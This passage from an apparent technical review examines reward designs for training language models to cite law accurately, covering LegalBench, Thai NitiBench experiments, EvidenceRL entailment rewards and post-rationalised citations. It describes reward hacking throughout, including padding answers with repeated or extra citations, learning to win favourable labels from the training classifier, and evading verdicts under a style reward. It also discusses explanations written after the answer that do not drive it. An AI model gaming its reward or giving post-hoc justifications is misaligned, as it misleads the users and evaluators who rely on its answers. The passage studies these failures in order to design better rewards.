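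They trained Qwen3-8B, an open model, with GRPO on 476 yes-or-no questions from LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tests, and evaluated it on 320 others. The questions covered 16 tasks, including hearsay, jurisdiction and contract terms. They instructed the model to end with "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No".

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy over all questions | 0.500 | 0.072 |
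| Share of questions with a usable answer | 0.900 | 0.109 |
| Accuracy when it gave an answer | 0.556 | 0.657 |
| Citations per answer | 0.056 | 0.609 |
| Legal-sounding words per answer | 0.094 | 1.075 |
| Average length in words | 107 | 193 |

The model had mostly stopped answering. Before training, it correctly replied "Answer: Yes" to one contract question. After training, it wrote 203 words about what happens when part of a contract is unenforceable, cited nothing, and never said yes or no. Accuracy fell on all 16 tasks and reached zero on nine.

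Sahoo and Shenk treat the rise in accuracy among the questions the model did answer as weak evidence that it could still reason. The result rests on about 35 answers, with a 95% confidence interval of 49% to 79%. On a smaller set of 84 questions, the same measure fell from 54.2% to 20.0%, or one correct answer out of five.

A limit on answer length may also explain the collapse. The software cut every answer off at 256 tokens, but the reward kept rising with length up to about 308 words, which is more than fits. Answers averaged 250 tokens in the second half of training. The verdict had to come last, so the cut-off may have removed it. Sahoo and Shenk cannot yet say whether the model learned to avoid committing to a verdict or ran out of room, and they suggest repeating the test with a higher limit. They do prove that never committing is an optimal strategy under this kind of reward, if committing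 doesn't affect the answer's length or style. This shows that the reward gives the model no reason to commit, but not that it caused the model to stop.

Either way, the experiment is better evidence about length than about citations. Citations had the largest weight in the reward and rose more than tenfold, but still averaged fewer than one per answer, so writing more was evidently easier than adding citations.

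#### Why the case names passed

Sahoo and Shenk also tried a format check, which tests whether a citation looks possible but doesn't look it up in a database. Each party's name in a case name must have at least three characters. A reporter citation must have a reporter on a list, a volume between 1 and 600, a page no higher than 9,999 and a year between 1789 and 2025. After training, the program found 12 case names in the answers to the 84-question set, eight of them distinct, and all 12 passed.

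The names were almost certain to pass, since any two three-letter words do. *Boxx v. Long* appeared five times. *Bowers v. Hardy* resembles the Supreme Court case *Bowers v. Hardwick*. But some of the odd names may come from the extraction, which kept only one word per party. "Shoe v. Washington" is probably *International Shoe v. Washington*, a real landmark case. Sahoo and Shenk therefore do not call any of the names hallucinations until someone has checked them against a case database.

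In an earlier abstract on the conference website, Sahoo and Shenk said that 89.3% of the trained model's citations were structurally implausible hallucinations. They dropped the claim from the current paper. The figure came from an average that scored every answer with no recognisable citation as zero, so it mostly reflected answers without citations.

The format check can also reject real cases because it allows no volume number above 600. It would reject *Mata v. Avianca*, 678 F. Supp. 3d 443, and *Malcolm v. National Gypsum*, 995 F.2d 348.

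### Real references from memory

Checking each reference against a database gives a better signal, although the clearest example is a course project about medicine. For the Stanford course CS224R, Goyal (*Reducing Citation Hallucinations in Large Language Models*) trained Llama-3.1-8B with GRPO to cite medical papers that exist. The checker looked up each reference in the scholarly indexes CrossRef and OpenAlex. The main part of the reward was the number of genuine references minus twice the number of false ones, divided by the total. Sentences without a citation reduced the reward slightly.

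The share of false references fell from 85.5% to 76.7% after training. The test used 40 questions with four answers each, and one training run per setting. Across the 160 answers, the number of genuine references rose from 168 to 287, while the average number of references per answer rose from 7.2 to 7.7. Most of the improvement therefore came from adding genuine references, and false ones fell only from about 6.2 to 5.9 per answer. An untrained 70-billion-parameter model from the same family did better than the trained model, with 68.5% false references.

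Goyal checked for several kinds of reward hacking and found no sign of them. Repeated references stayed near 10%, and no sentence carried four or more citations. Another check, which looked at answers with a positive score, is less convincing because there were only three such answers before training (1.9% of all answers) and four after (2.5%). They cited 2.5 references on average before training, which suggests that they scored well by citing little, and 7.5 after, close to the average for all answers.

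Even with the double penalty, the formula could be diluted in the same way as Hu and colleagues' score, by repeating a genuine reference. One genuine and one false reference give (1 − 2) ÷ 2, or −0.5, while nine copies of the genuine one and the same false one give (9 − 2) ÷ 10, or 0.7. The model did not exploit this, perhaps because repeating an entry in a numbered reference list is less natural than naming the same statute several times in a paragraph. A model trained on legal writing might therefore exploit it.

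### Testing the repairs

Four obvious repairs are to count each authority once, cap the number of authorities, subtract a fixed penalty for each false one, and require a correct answer. The first three change how the program scores the citations, and the table shows their effect on five answers. The cap gives zero to any answer with more than five distinct authorities. Under the fixed penalty, an answer with at least one citation starts at 1 and loses 0.5 for each distinct false authority.

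| What the answer cites | Share of all citations | Share of distinct authorities | Distinct share with a cap of five | Fixed charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One genuine, one false | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| One genuine nine times, one false | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Four different genuine, one false | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Nine different genuine, one false | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.5 |
| One genuine only | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

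Counting distinct authorities stops simple repetition, but the model can still pad its answer with different ones. Tax statutes make this easy. Section 121, for example, has many subsections and paragraphs, and a program that counts each as a separate authority will reward a model for listing them. Treating the whole section as one authority would prevent this, but the checker could not then distinguish the exemption in 121(a) from the limit in 121(b).

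A cap on the number of citations limits padding but doesn't remove the incentive for it, because an answer with four real authorities and one false one still scores 0.8. The cap may also penalise a proper answer to a question that needs six authorities.

The fixed penalty is the only one of the three under which extra genuine citations never make up for a false one. But if a genuine case is missing from the database and the checker treats it as fabricated, the model loses 0.5 for citing a real case. A penalty can also encourage a model to cite nothing. Even under Goyal's reward, which gave −1 to an answer with no references, such an answer scored better than the trained model's average of −1.31.

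Requiring a correct answer stops good citations from making up for a wrong conclusion, as they could in the section 121 example, but a padded correct answer can still outscore an unpadded one. Hu and colleagues' model learned to repeat itself even though the main rewards for the legal task were active throughout. The size of the reward for correctness also matters. Sahoo and Shenk calculate that a bare "Answer: Yes" scored about −1.1 under their reward, while answers in the second half of training averaged about 1.0, so a correct answer would have to earn a bonus of more than 2 for the short version to compete. They also suggest putting the answer first, ending the length reward below the cut-off, and counting only citations that a case database confirms. Counting confirmed citations would still reward quantity, and a model could raise its score by citing *International Shoe* in every answer.

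For a developer with a good database, the arithmetic favours a fixed penalty for each distinct false authority, applied only to correct answers. Nobody in these studies trained a model that way. Hu and colleagues changed the timing of their reward, and Sahoo and Shenk proposed fixes but did not test them, so the combination might have loopholes that a small table does not show.

The table's last row shows one loophole, in which a single genuine authority earns full marks whatever its subject. Goyal's model moved toward citing real papers that were less relevant to the question. Asked how cannabidiol affects liver enzymes, the model cited a study on that subject before training. After training, it cited better-known papers on cannabidiol for anxiety, epilepsy and schizophrenia.

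## Rewarding citations to the law that governs the question

To reward relevance, a checker has to know which authorities govern the question, and the usual way to provide this is an expert's list. Citation F1 scores how well an answer's citations match the list, by combining precision (how much of what the answer cites is right) with recall (how much of the list it cites):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

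Suppose an expert lists three sections for a tax question, and the prompt supplies ten sections that include those three.

| What the answer cites | Precision | Recall | Ordinary average | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two right sections | 1 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Two right and two wrong | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| All ten supplied sections | 0.3 | 1 | 0.65 | 0.46 |
| One wrong section | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

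An ordinary average would rank the answer that cites every section above the one that cites two right sections and two wrong ones. The harmonic mean is closer to the lower of the two numbers, so a model cannot score well by citing every section in its prompt.

### Where the list comes from

A database is enough to check that a section exists, but deciding whether it governs a particular question takes someone with legal knowledge. For *NitiBench*, a benchmark on Thai law, Akarajaradwong, Pothavorn and colleagues (2025) hired 34 law students, recent graduates and law-firm employees to match questions with the sections that govern them, at a total cost of about $8,000. For the commercial-law part, one annotator wrote a question and answer from a given section, and a second reviewed them. The result was 3,729 test questions, each with exactly one right section.

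The tax part comes from rulings on the Thai Revenue Department's website, in which officials answered real inquiries. A language model extracted the sections that the rulings mentioned. The team dropped requests for discretionary decisions, such as extending a tax deadline, and kept only rulings from 2021 onward to keep the law current. This left only 50 rulings, with an average of 2.62 correct sections each.

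Both methods can produce a faulty list. A question written from one section may also involve another, and an answer that correctly cites both then has a precision of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67. A section that officials mentioned only in passing in a tax ruling may count as a right answer. Lists also go out of date. Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot (2026) found in *NitiBench+* that after two years, 2.3% of the citations in the commercial test no longer matched the current text. None of the tax citations had gone out of date, but Parliament had amended 72% of the cited sections at least once, so that list will need regular checking.

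### Training on commercial law, testing on tax rulings

The gated reward in the section 121 example comes from a study by Akarajaradwong and colleagues, who trained three models on Thai commercial and financial law. Each had seven billion parameters, which is small by current standards. One was Qwen2.5, a general model. The other two, Typhoon2 and OpenThaiGPT1.5, share its design, but their developers had trained them further on Thai text.

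For each question, the embedding model BGE-M3 retrieved ten sections. An embedding model turns text into numbers so that software can compare texts by meaning. The model under test then wrote its reasoning, an answer, and the identification numbers of the sections it cited. It had to choose from the ten retrieved sections, so it did not need to remember section numbers.

The researchers compared supervised fine-tuning with GRPO, using groups of ten answers. They added a reward for the answer itself to the citation reward, and tried two versions of it. One used BGE-M3 to score how similar the answer was to a reference answer. The other used a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, as a judge of coverage (how much of the reference answer the response includes) and consistency (whether it avoids contradicting the reference). These are the citation F1 scores, averaged over three runs of each trained model:

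| Test and model | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | GRPO with similarity | GRPO with judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial: Qwen2.5 | 0.410 | 0.569 | 0.715 | 0.680 |
| Commercial: Typhoon2 | 0.360 | 0.574 | 0.683 | 0.651 |
| Commercial: OpenThaiGPT1.5 | 0.430 | 0.561 | 0.702 | 0.720 |
| Tax: Qwen2.5 | 0.211 | 0.098 | 0.156 | 0.168 |
| Tax: Typhoon2 | 0.127 | 0.107 | 0.211 | 0.204 |
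| Tax: OpenThaiGPT1.5 | 0.185 | 0.104 | 0.248 | 0.209 |

On thousands of commercial law questions, GRPO beat supervised fine-tuning for every model and with either answer reward. *Aligning LLMs for Thai Legal Question Answering with Efficient Semantic-Similarity Rewards*, the published version of the study, also claims a 31% improvement over instruction tuning in the average of citation F1, coverage and consistency. That figure compares Typhoon2 with its starting version. The improvement is about 14% over the version that had supervised fine-tuning on the same legal questions.

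The tax results are much weaker. Supervised fine-tuning lowered the score of all three models to around 0.10. GRPO improved the two Thai-adapted models but made Qwen2.5 worse. The test has only 50 rulings, so OpenThaiGPT1.5's gain of 0.063 is equivalent to about three rulings going from no credit to full credit, and Qwen2.5's loss is equivalent to slightly fewer than three going the other way. Repeating the test three times shows how much a model's answers vary on those rulings, but not how it would do on 50 others.

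Akarajaradwong and colleagues suggest that the Thai-adapted models already understood these problems better, and that GRPO made them produce their good answers more often. But both models started below Qwen2.5 on tax citations, and training only brought Typhoon2 up to Qwen2.5's starting score. Sampling many answers per question from each model before GRPO would test the explanation by showing whether the Thai-adapted models find the right sections at least once on more questions than Qwen2.5 does.

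The rulings were new to the models, but the 35 laws behind the training questions include the Revenue Code, which most of the rulings concern. The change in the type of question may matter more. A program wrote each training question from a single section, whereas a tax ruling starts with a taxpayer's circumstances and usually applies several sections. The reference answers in the tax test are also about eight times as long, averaging 606 characters against 75. The experiment therefore shows poor transfer from simple questions to real cases at least as much as from commercial law to tax.

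Much larger models of the time did no better than the small trained models at citing commercial law. GPT-4o had a citation F1 of 0.714, Gemini 1.5 Pro 0.651 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.595. They were well ahead on tax, with 0.438, 0.332 and 0.457 respectively. The comparison is approximate because the larger models' scores come from the original benchmark tests, where the prompts included three worked examples. On commercial law, a small model could match the larger models' citations without matching their answers. Claude had the lowest citation F1 of the three larger models but the highest coverage, at 0.897, while the best of the small trained models reached 0.774.

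### What happens without a reward for the answer

The researchers trained OpenThaiGPT1.5 with several other combinations of rewards. In the last row below, the model had to list its citations before answering.

| Rewards used in training | Commercial F1 | Commercial coverage | Commercial consistency | Tax F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.430 | 0.556 | 0.823 | 0.185 |
| Citations only | 0.670 | 0.548 | 0.804 | 0.166 |
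| Citations and similarity | 0.702 | 0.721 | 0.855 | 0.248 |
| Citations and judge | 0.720 | 0.668 | 0.871 | 0.209 |
| Citations, similarity and judge | 0.691 | 0.611 | 0.853 | 0.183 |
| Citations and similarity, citing first | 0.655 | 0.707 | 0.853 | 0.217 |

With citation rewards alone, the model became much better at choosing the right section, but its answers, which those rewards ignore, got slightly worse. This decline was much smaller than the collapse Sahoo and Shenk saw when they rewarded legal style. Still, a developer who looked only at citation F1 would have seen a large improvement and missed the decline in the answers.

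Adding either answer reward also improved the citations, and on tax it turned a small loss into a gain. A plausible reason is that a model is more likely to give an answer close to the reference if it has understood the right section, so the added reward favours understanding the section as well as choosing it. Using both answer rewards together was worse than using either one alone, but Akarajaradwong and colleagues added the scores without adjusting their weights, so this does not show that the two are incompatible.

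Asking for citations before the answer lowered citation F1 on both tests, even though a lawyer should find the law before reaching a conclusion. The model wrote its reasoning first in either case, so it could consider the law before answering even when the citations came last. Writing the answer may also have helped it determine which sections it was relying on. These comparisons use one model and, apparently, one training run for each reward, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

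### Why similarity worked on commercial law and not on tax

Training is cheaper when similarity is the reward. It took 104 hours of processor time and cost about $85, compared with 264 hours and $216 for the version with a judge. Answers more similar to the reference also tended to have better coverage and consistency on the commercial test, but there was almost no such relationship on the tax test.

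A short answer about a single section is unlikely to sound right if it is wrong. If the reference answer is that a company must keep its accounts for five years, a correct answer will use much the same words. A tax ruling involves several steps of reasoning, and changing a few words can reverse its conclusion. "She can exclude the gain because she lived there for two of the last five years" is very similar to "She cannot exclude the gain because she did not live there for two of the last five years". An embedding model can score these sentences as close in meaning because they discuss the same rule, even though they reach opposite conclusions. A long answer may also cover the right topics without connecting them properly.

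The effect of this weakness on training is less certain. On the tax test, OpenThaiGPT1.5's coverage fell from 0.337 to 0.250 with the similarity reward and rose to 0.367 with the judge. But Typhoon2's coverage improved with both, to 0.363 with similarity and 0.380 with the judge. The test has only 50 rulings, so this is mild evidence that a judge is worth the extra cost for tax. A more direct reward would test whether the reasoning works, which requires checking the derivation as well as the final answer.

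### How far retrieval limits the score

A model that may cite only the supplied sections cannot cite one that the search missed, so retrieval limits its recall. But the model can improve precision by discarding irrelevant sections, which means its citation F1 can exceed that of the retrieved list. The retriever's F1, 0.922 on commercial law and 0.481 on tax, is therefore not an upper limit on a model's citation F1, although Akarajaradwong and colleagues describe it as one.

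Those two figures also can't be F1 scores for the full list of ten sections. Each commercial question has one correct section, so a list of ten has a precision of at most 0.1 and an F1 of at most 0.18. Tax rulings have an average of 2.62 correct sections each, so the F1 for tax is at most about 0.42. Akarajaradwong and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy, but the figures may be recall, the share of correct sections that the search found.

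If so, 0.922 is the correct limit for commercial law. A perfect reader would cite the right section alone whenever it appeared, scoring 1 on those questions and 0 on the others, for an average of 0.922. For tax, the limit would be higher than 0.481. If a ruling has three right sections and the search finds only one, a model that cites just that section has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.33 and an F1 of 0.5, which is higher than the recall. If the search found 48.1% of the right sections for every ruling, a perfect reader would average 0.65. If it found all the sections for some rulings and none for the rest, the average would be 0.481. The limit would lie between these two averages.

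The best small model scored 0.248 on tax, so on this reading it fell well short of what its search results allowed. In the original *NitiBench* tests, the larger models still did poorly on tax when given all the right sections, which also suggests that search was only part of the problem. A developer who sees low recall should therefore first check whether the sections the model failed to cite were in the prompt, because better search will not help if they were.

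### Results from newer models

*NitiBench+*, the sequel to the original benchmark, tests 33 models on 500 court cases from 17 fields of law, using the law in force when the court decided each case. In the most realistic setting, the model searches Thai statutes itself, with no limit on the number of searches. GPT-6.1 Sol had the highest citation F1, at 0.657, and the 13 proprietary models ranged from 0.46 to 0.66. Tax was one of the three fields with the lowest average answer scores, though the averages for all 17 were within a point of each other on a ten-point scale. These scores aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones because the questions and search methods differ.

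When the researchers supplied only the sections the court had relied on, the proprietary models' citation F1 rose to between 0.86 and 0.92. Some of that increase came from not having to find the right law, but the models also no longer had to tell relevant sections from irrelevant ones. Isolating the effect of search would require supplying the right sections mixed with plausible wrong ones.

The newer tests also show that legal training can damage a model's ability to find the law. After training on Thai legal text, OpenThai 2.0 Legal stopped using the search tool altogether. Its citation F1 with the tool available was 0.005, compared with 0.194 for its base model. GLM 5.3 FlashX Legal, another legally trained model, searched more than its predecessor, and its F1 was higher, at 0.459 compared with 0.414. The benchmark report does not specify whether either developer used citation rewards,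 so these results are evidence about legal training in general. The earlier study would have missed such a failure because it always placed ten sections in the prompt. Rewarding citations to supplied text also cannot teach a model when to search if it never has to search during training.

Training on tax itself may avoid some of the difficulty of transfer. *Enhancing large language models for legal question answering* (Tantapong, 2025), a thesis on Thailand's land and building tax, reports that small models could match leading large ones after training that put grounding first and included difficult wrong examples. This is encouraging for a tool that covers a single Act, but it is weak evidence about a model that must work across a whole tax code.

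#### How much the extra citations matter

In *NitiBench+*, answers with better citations tended to score higher. Judge models marked each answer out of ten using the scale for Thai bar examinations. On average, a model's answers with a citation F1 of at least 0.75 scored 2.3 points higher than its answers that cited none of the court's sections. But citations explained only 13% of the differences in score between a given model's answers, and even that figure partly reflects the marking scheme, which directly rewards correct citations.

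Recall was more strongly related to the marks than precision was. Answers that cited all the court's sections and at least as many others still scored above the model's average. Of the extra sections, 78% came from the same Act as one of the court's, and some may be relevant provisions that the court had no need to mention. F1 counts them all as errors, so a model trained on it may learn to leave out useful context.

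This suggests giving recall more weight in a reward for legal research, where missing the governing section is usually worse than including a related one. Harvey gave precision more weight for document review, which makes sense when a user has to check many citations. The right balance depends on who will read the answer, and neither choice fixes a list that leaves out relevant law.

### Why citation F1 is not a hallucination rate

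A model can have a low citation F1 without inventing citations. If it cites all ten supplied sections when only one is right, every citation is real and its F1 is 0.18. *NitiBench+* counts invented citations separately, by checking whether each cited law and section exists. When answering from memory, Claude Fable 5.1 invented none of the 6,157 sections it cited, yet no model's citation F1 in that test was above 0.60. The rise in citation F1 in the earlier study therefore doesn't show an equal fall in hallucinations, because most of it could have come from choosing better among real sections.

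A perfect F1 does not rule out hallucination either. The $500,000 answer in the section 121 example misstated the law, yet it had a perfect F1 and passed the supplied-text check. F1 also does not detect that a model has used the wrong version of the right section. In *NitiBench+*, where an amendment had changed the relevant rule, giving models the current text instead of the text in force at the time lowered their marks by 0.45 points but their citation F1 by only 0.04.

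Coverage and consistency catch some of these errors, but they compare the answer with a reference answer, not with the statute. An answer that includes everything in the reference can get full marks on both even if it adds a false statement about something the reference does not mention. The models in the Thai study also listed their citations at the end without linking them to particular statements, so the reward could not match a false statement to the section meant to support it. Finding such an error requires an entailment check, which compares each claim with the text of its cited source.

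## Rewarding claims that the source supports

An entailment check compares a premise, taken from the source, with a hypothesis, taken from the answer. The usual tool is a natural language inference (NLI) classifier, a small language model trained on sentence pairs labelled by people. It estimates three probabilities that add up to 1: that the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), that it makes it false (contradiction), and that it does neither (neutral). Subtracting the probability of contradiction from that of entailment gives a score between −1 and 1.

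Section 121(b) limits a single home seller's exemption to $250,000. These invented figures show how a good classifier might rate three claims against that text:

| Claim | Entailment | Contradiction | Neutral | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single seller can exempt up to $250,000 | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.95 |
| A single seller can exempt up to $500,000 | 0.02 | 0.93 | 0.05 | −0.91 |
| The seller must buy another home within two years | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.84 | −0.10 |

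An entailment check could therefore catch the $500,000 answer, which citation F1 missed.

### How EvidenceRL calculates the reward

Tamo and colleagues built their training method, EvidenceRL, around this score. They developed it mainly for diagnosing heart disease and also applied it to American bar exam questions. The general calculation has four steps:

1. The program joins the basic facts of the case to one source at a time. For a patient, this means the main complaint and history together with, for example, an imaging report. Putting all the sources into one premise would exceed the classifier's input limit and drown out the relevant one.
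2. The classifier compares the model's explanation with each of these premises, and the program subtracts the probability of contradiction from that of entailment.
3. The program keeps the score furthest from zero, whether positive or negative.
4. It rescales that score to run from 0 to 1, doubles it, and adds up to 1 point for correctness and 1 for the right format.

reward = format + correctness + 2 × (strongest score + 1) ÷ 2

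The doubling and the halving cancel out, so a fully supported explanation earns 2 points more than a fully contradicted one, while a correct answer earns only 1 point more than a wrong one.

The third step can hide an error. Suppose the model generates an explanation that a single seller who owned and lived in her home for three of the last five years meets the conditions and can exempt $500,000. The explanation might score 0.88 when paired with section 121(a), which sets the conditions, but −0.75 when paired with section 121(b), which sets the limit. The program keeps the 0.88 and discards the −0.75 that reflects the contradiction.

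For the bar exam, Tamo and colleagues changed the calculation. Each question comes with a passage of legal authority that supports the right answer. The program splits the explanation into sentences, scores each one against the passage, and takes the average. A contradiction now always lowers the score, but supported sentences can outweigh it. In this example, a supported sentence scores 0.95, an unsupported one 0 and a contradicted one −0.95:

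| Sentences in the explanation | Average score | Grounding points (out of 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Four supported | 0.95 | 1.95 |
| Three supported, one unsupported | 0.71 | 1.71 |
| Three supported, one contradicted | 0.48 | 1.48 |
| Four supported, one contradicted | 0.57 | 1.57 |

Tamo and colleagues count a score above 0.5 as support when they sort answers into categories. The explanation with one unsupported sentence passes comfortably by that standard. The one with a contradicted sentence just fails, but would pass with one more supported sentence. The easiest sentence to add is a copy of the passage, which encourages the same kind of padding that Hu and colleagues saw when their model repeated genuine statutes.

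Averaging may also discourage legal analysis. The passage states a rule and doesn't mention the people in the question, so it can't entail a sentence such as "Maria lived there for three years and therefore qualifies". If the program compares each sentence with the passage alone, as the description of the legal version suggests, a model gets a higher reward for restating the rule than for applying it. Yet the prompt instructs the model to connect the rule to the facts and not merely repeat it.

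A developer could use the lowest sentence score instead, so that high scores could not offset a low one. But then one sentence that applies the rule to the facts, or one mistake by the classifier, would give a sound explanation a low reward. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) gave each sentence its own reward, which partly avoids both problems because a low score then affects mainly the sentence that received it.

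### What changed on the bar exam

The questions come from the Multistate Bar Examination, a multiple-choice test that American states use to license lawyers. They date from 1972 to 1998 and cover six subjects, including contracts, torts and criminal law. Tamo and colleagues trained four small models on 954 questions with GRPO, using groups of eight answers. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, improved the most:

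| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: the model chose the right letter | 57.3% | 60.7% |
| Correct and supported by the evidence | 18.8% | 41.0% |
| Correct but contradicted by the evidence ("lucky guesses") | 12.8% | 4.3% |
| Wrong and contradicted by the evidence ("hallucinations") | 10.3% | 6.0% |
| Faithfulness: share of the correct answers that the evidence supported | 32.8% | 67.6% |

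A claim counts as supported if its score is above 0.5, contradicted if it is below −0.5, and weak if it is in between. The text of the paper gives the final share of lucky guesses as 43.3%, but this must be a misprint for 4.3%, because 43.3% and 41.0% add up to more than the share of correct answers.

The gain in accuracy could easily be due to chance, because the 95% confidence intervals extend about nine points either side of both figures and overlap almost completely. The change in support is much larger, though the test is smaller than it appears. Tamo and colleagues say it has 173 questions, but their percentages do not fit that number. For example, 18.8% of 173 is about 32.5 questions. Every percentage calculated over the whole test fits 117 questions, and the confidence intervals are about the right width for 117. The paper does not explain the difference.

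With 117 questions, the percentages can be converted into whole numbers of answers. The paper doesn't report how many answers were wrong but supported by the evidence, though subtracting the other categories from the total gives that number.

| Support from the evidence | Correct before | Correct after | Wrong before | Wrong after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 22 | 48 | 8 | 26 |
| Weak | 30 | 18 | 30 | 13 |
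| Contradicted | 15 | 5 | 12 | 7 |
| Total | 67 | 71 | 50 | 46 |

Training made the explanations agree with the passage far more often, whether or not the answer was right. Correct and supported answers rose by 26, but wrong but supported answers also rose, by 18. By the same subtraction, wrong but supported answers rose less for the other three models, from 18 to 24, from 22 to 25 and from 20 to 27.

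Wrong answers with supported explanations are the hardest errors for a lawyer to spot. The model can state the rule in the passage accurately and still apply it wrongly or choose the wrong letter. Before training, 22 of Llama's 30 supported explanations (73%) came with a right answer, compared with 48 of 74 (65%) after training. The fall could be due to chance, but there is no sign that supported explanations became a better guide to correct answers. The "hallucination" figure doesn't capture this problem because it includes only wrong answers that the passage contradicts. Those fell from 12 to 7, while all wrong answers fell from 50 to 46.

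The weights in the reward make this result unsurprising, because a fully supported explanation can make up for a wrong answer.

#### Who scored the explanations

The classifier that supplied the legal reward also scored the legal results. It is a general-purpose DeBERTa model, which Tamo and colleagues chose because they found no public NLI model trained on law. If the classifier tends to give high scores to sentences that reuse the passage's wording, the model trained on its reward would learn to write such sentences, and its test scores would rise.

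Tamo and colleagues checked their results with a second classifier, but apparently only in medicine. They report the check for five models, as in their medical results, but they trained only four on law. They also attribute the smaller gains measured with this classifier to its lack of biomedical training. The classifier was a DeBERTa model, the type already used for the legal reward, so it would not have been much of an independent check on the legal results.

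In medicine, the second classifier confirmed the direction of the changes but not their size. Correct and supported diagnoses rose by 5 to 30 percentage points, depending on the model, when labeled by the classifier used in training, but by 1 to 16 points when labeled by the second. Wrong and contradicted diagnoses fell by up to 13 points with the training classifier and by no more than 1.8 with the second. The second classifier's lack of medical training may explain some of the gap. The models may also have partly learned to get favorable labels from the training classifier. If the bar exam gains shrank similarly under a second classifier, a real but modest improvement would remain, but nobody has measured whether they do.

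The legal baseline is also uncertain because Tamo and colleagues do not make clear whether the untrained and trained models saw the same passages. They describe their untrained models as working without retrieval, but in the legal experiments a model could receive either the supporting passage or three retrieved ones, depending on the experiment. If only the trained model had the passage in its prompt, some of the gain in support would come from having the text.

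### Separating grounding from correctness

A reward for right answers can improve grounding on its own, much as adding an answer reward improved citations in the Thai experiments. To separate the grounding reward's effect from the answer reward's in medicine, Tamo and colleagues trained three models with and without the grounding reward. The grounding score below is the average over the sources, from −1 to 1. The diagnosis score is an F1 comparing the model's top three diagnoses with those in the patient's record.

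| Model and measure | Before training | Correctness and format rewards | Grounding reward added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B: grounding | 0.453 | 0.564 | 0.770 |
| Llama-3.2-3B: diagnosis | 0.370 | 0.575 | 0.545 |
| Gemma-3-4B: grounding | 0.343 | 0.394 | 0.540 |
| Gemma-3-4B: diagnosis | 0.442 | 0.497 | 0.468 |
| Gemma-3-12B: grounding | 0.215 | 0.258 | 0.380 |
| Gemma-3-12B: diagnosis | 0.465 | 0.542 | 0.493 |

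Correctness and format rewards alone produced between a quarter and a third of the total gain in grounding. The grounding reward added the rest, at least as the training classifier measured it.

The grounding reward also reduced accuracy. Tamo and colleagues call the reduction small. That is fair for Llama-3.2-3B, which lost 0.030 of its 0.205 gain, but Gemma-3-4B lost about half of its gain in diagnosis, and Gemma-3-12B lost nearly two-thirds. A developer might accept these losses if the explanations were more reliable, though the weaker results from the second classifier make the reward less attractive.

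Tamo and colleagues also tried training on grounding alone. They collected explanations from eight models, then trained each model to prefer the best-supported explanation for each patient over the worst-supported, regardless of whether the diagnosis was right. For Llama-3.2-3B, the share of correct diagnoses with support rose from 72.5% to 82.2%, but the diagnosis score barely changed. Gemma-3-4B did better with this method than with the full EvidenceRL reward (86.4% compared with 76.4%), with almost the same diagnosis score. Some of the improvement may come from imitating explanations by stronger models.

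Supervised fine-tuning did much worse. In every training example, at least two of the top three diagnoses were both correct and supported, yet the Gemma models' grounding scores fell almost to zero after they learned to imitate these examples. The models seem to have learned the style of a supported explanation without learning to match the explanation to the patient.

No comparison of this kind exists for law. The bar exam results come only from training with the full reward, so they can't show how much of the improvement a reward for the correct answer letter alone would have produced.

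### Whether the answer came from the source

An entailment score measures whether an explanation agrees with a source, but not whether the model used the source to reach its answer. A model that learned the $250,000 limit in training can write the figure first and then cite section 121(b), and the result looks the same as an answer derived from the text. This matters when the law has changed, because the memorized figure may then be wrong.

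Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call the two properties correctness and faithfulness. A citation is correct if the document supports the statement. It is faithful if it is correct and the document had a causal effect on the statement. They call it post-rationalisation when a model answers from memory and then looks for a document that supports the answer. Under these definitions, what Tamo and colleagues call faithfulness is a measure of correctness, since it counts right answers whose explanations agree with the evidence. It does not directly measure what caused the answer.

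Wallat and colleagues tested for post-rationalisation with Command R+, a model Cohere had trained to answer with citations. They asked it questions about facts in Wikipedia, with five documents for each. They then took a short phrase that the model had supported with a citation, such as "Emperor Penguin", added it to the end of a different document, and asked the question again. The phrase alone doesn't support the answer, so a model that cited the altered document was probably matching words.

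The results depended heavily on which document was altered. Command R+ cited the altered document in 12% of cases when the document was chosen at random. The figure was 57% when the model had judged the document relevant but not cited it before, and 55% when it had cited the document for something else. These percentages count only cases in which the model repeated the original phrase in its new answer.

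Wallat and colleagues summarise this as up to 57% of citations being post-rationalised, but the experiment doesn't show that. It measured how often the model cited a document because of a planted phrase, not how many of its ordinary citations were post-rationalised. A phrase at the end of a relevant document may also look like genuine support. For example, "Emperor Penguin" is more convincing after a paragraph on large penguins than after one on railways. The experiment tested only one model and no legal questions. It does show that a model trained to cite can attach a citation because words match, and an entailment reward would catch this only when the document fails to support the statement.

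In its bar exam experiments, EvidenceRL prompted the model to write the answer letter first and then the explanation, with no other reasoning before the letter. Language models write from left to right, so the explanation could not have influenced the letter. The legal passage could have, if it was in the prompt, because the model processes the whole prompt before writing. But the grounding reward scored only the explanation. Putting the explanation first would not settle whether it influenced the answer, and in the Thai experiments, citing after the answer gave a better citation F1.

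#### Reasoning that does no work

Putting the reasoning first helps only if the model relies on it. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested this by cutting the reasoning off at each point, making the model answer immediately, and recording the probability of the answer it had eventually given. They then averaged the differences between these probabilities and the probability after the full reasoning. If the model gives the answer $250,000 a probability of 95% before reasoning and 97% after, the average is close to zero, meaning the reasoning had almost no effect on the answer.

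Their other measure tests whether the reasoning leads someone else to the answer, which is closer to what a supervising lawyer would want to know. They deleted any explicit statement of the answer and gave the remaining reasoning to another model, once with the question and once without. The reasoning passed if that model reached the same answer both times.

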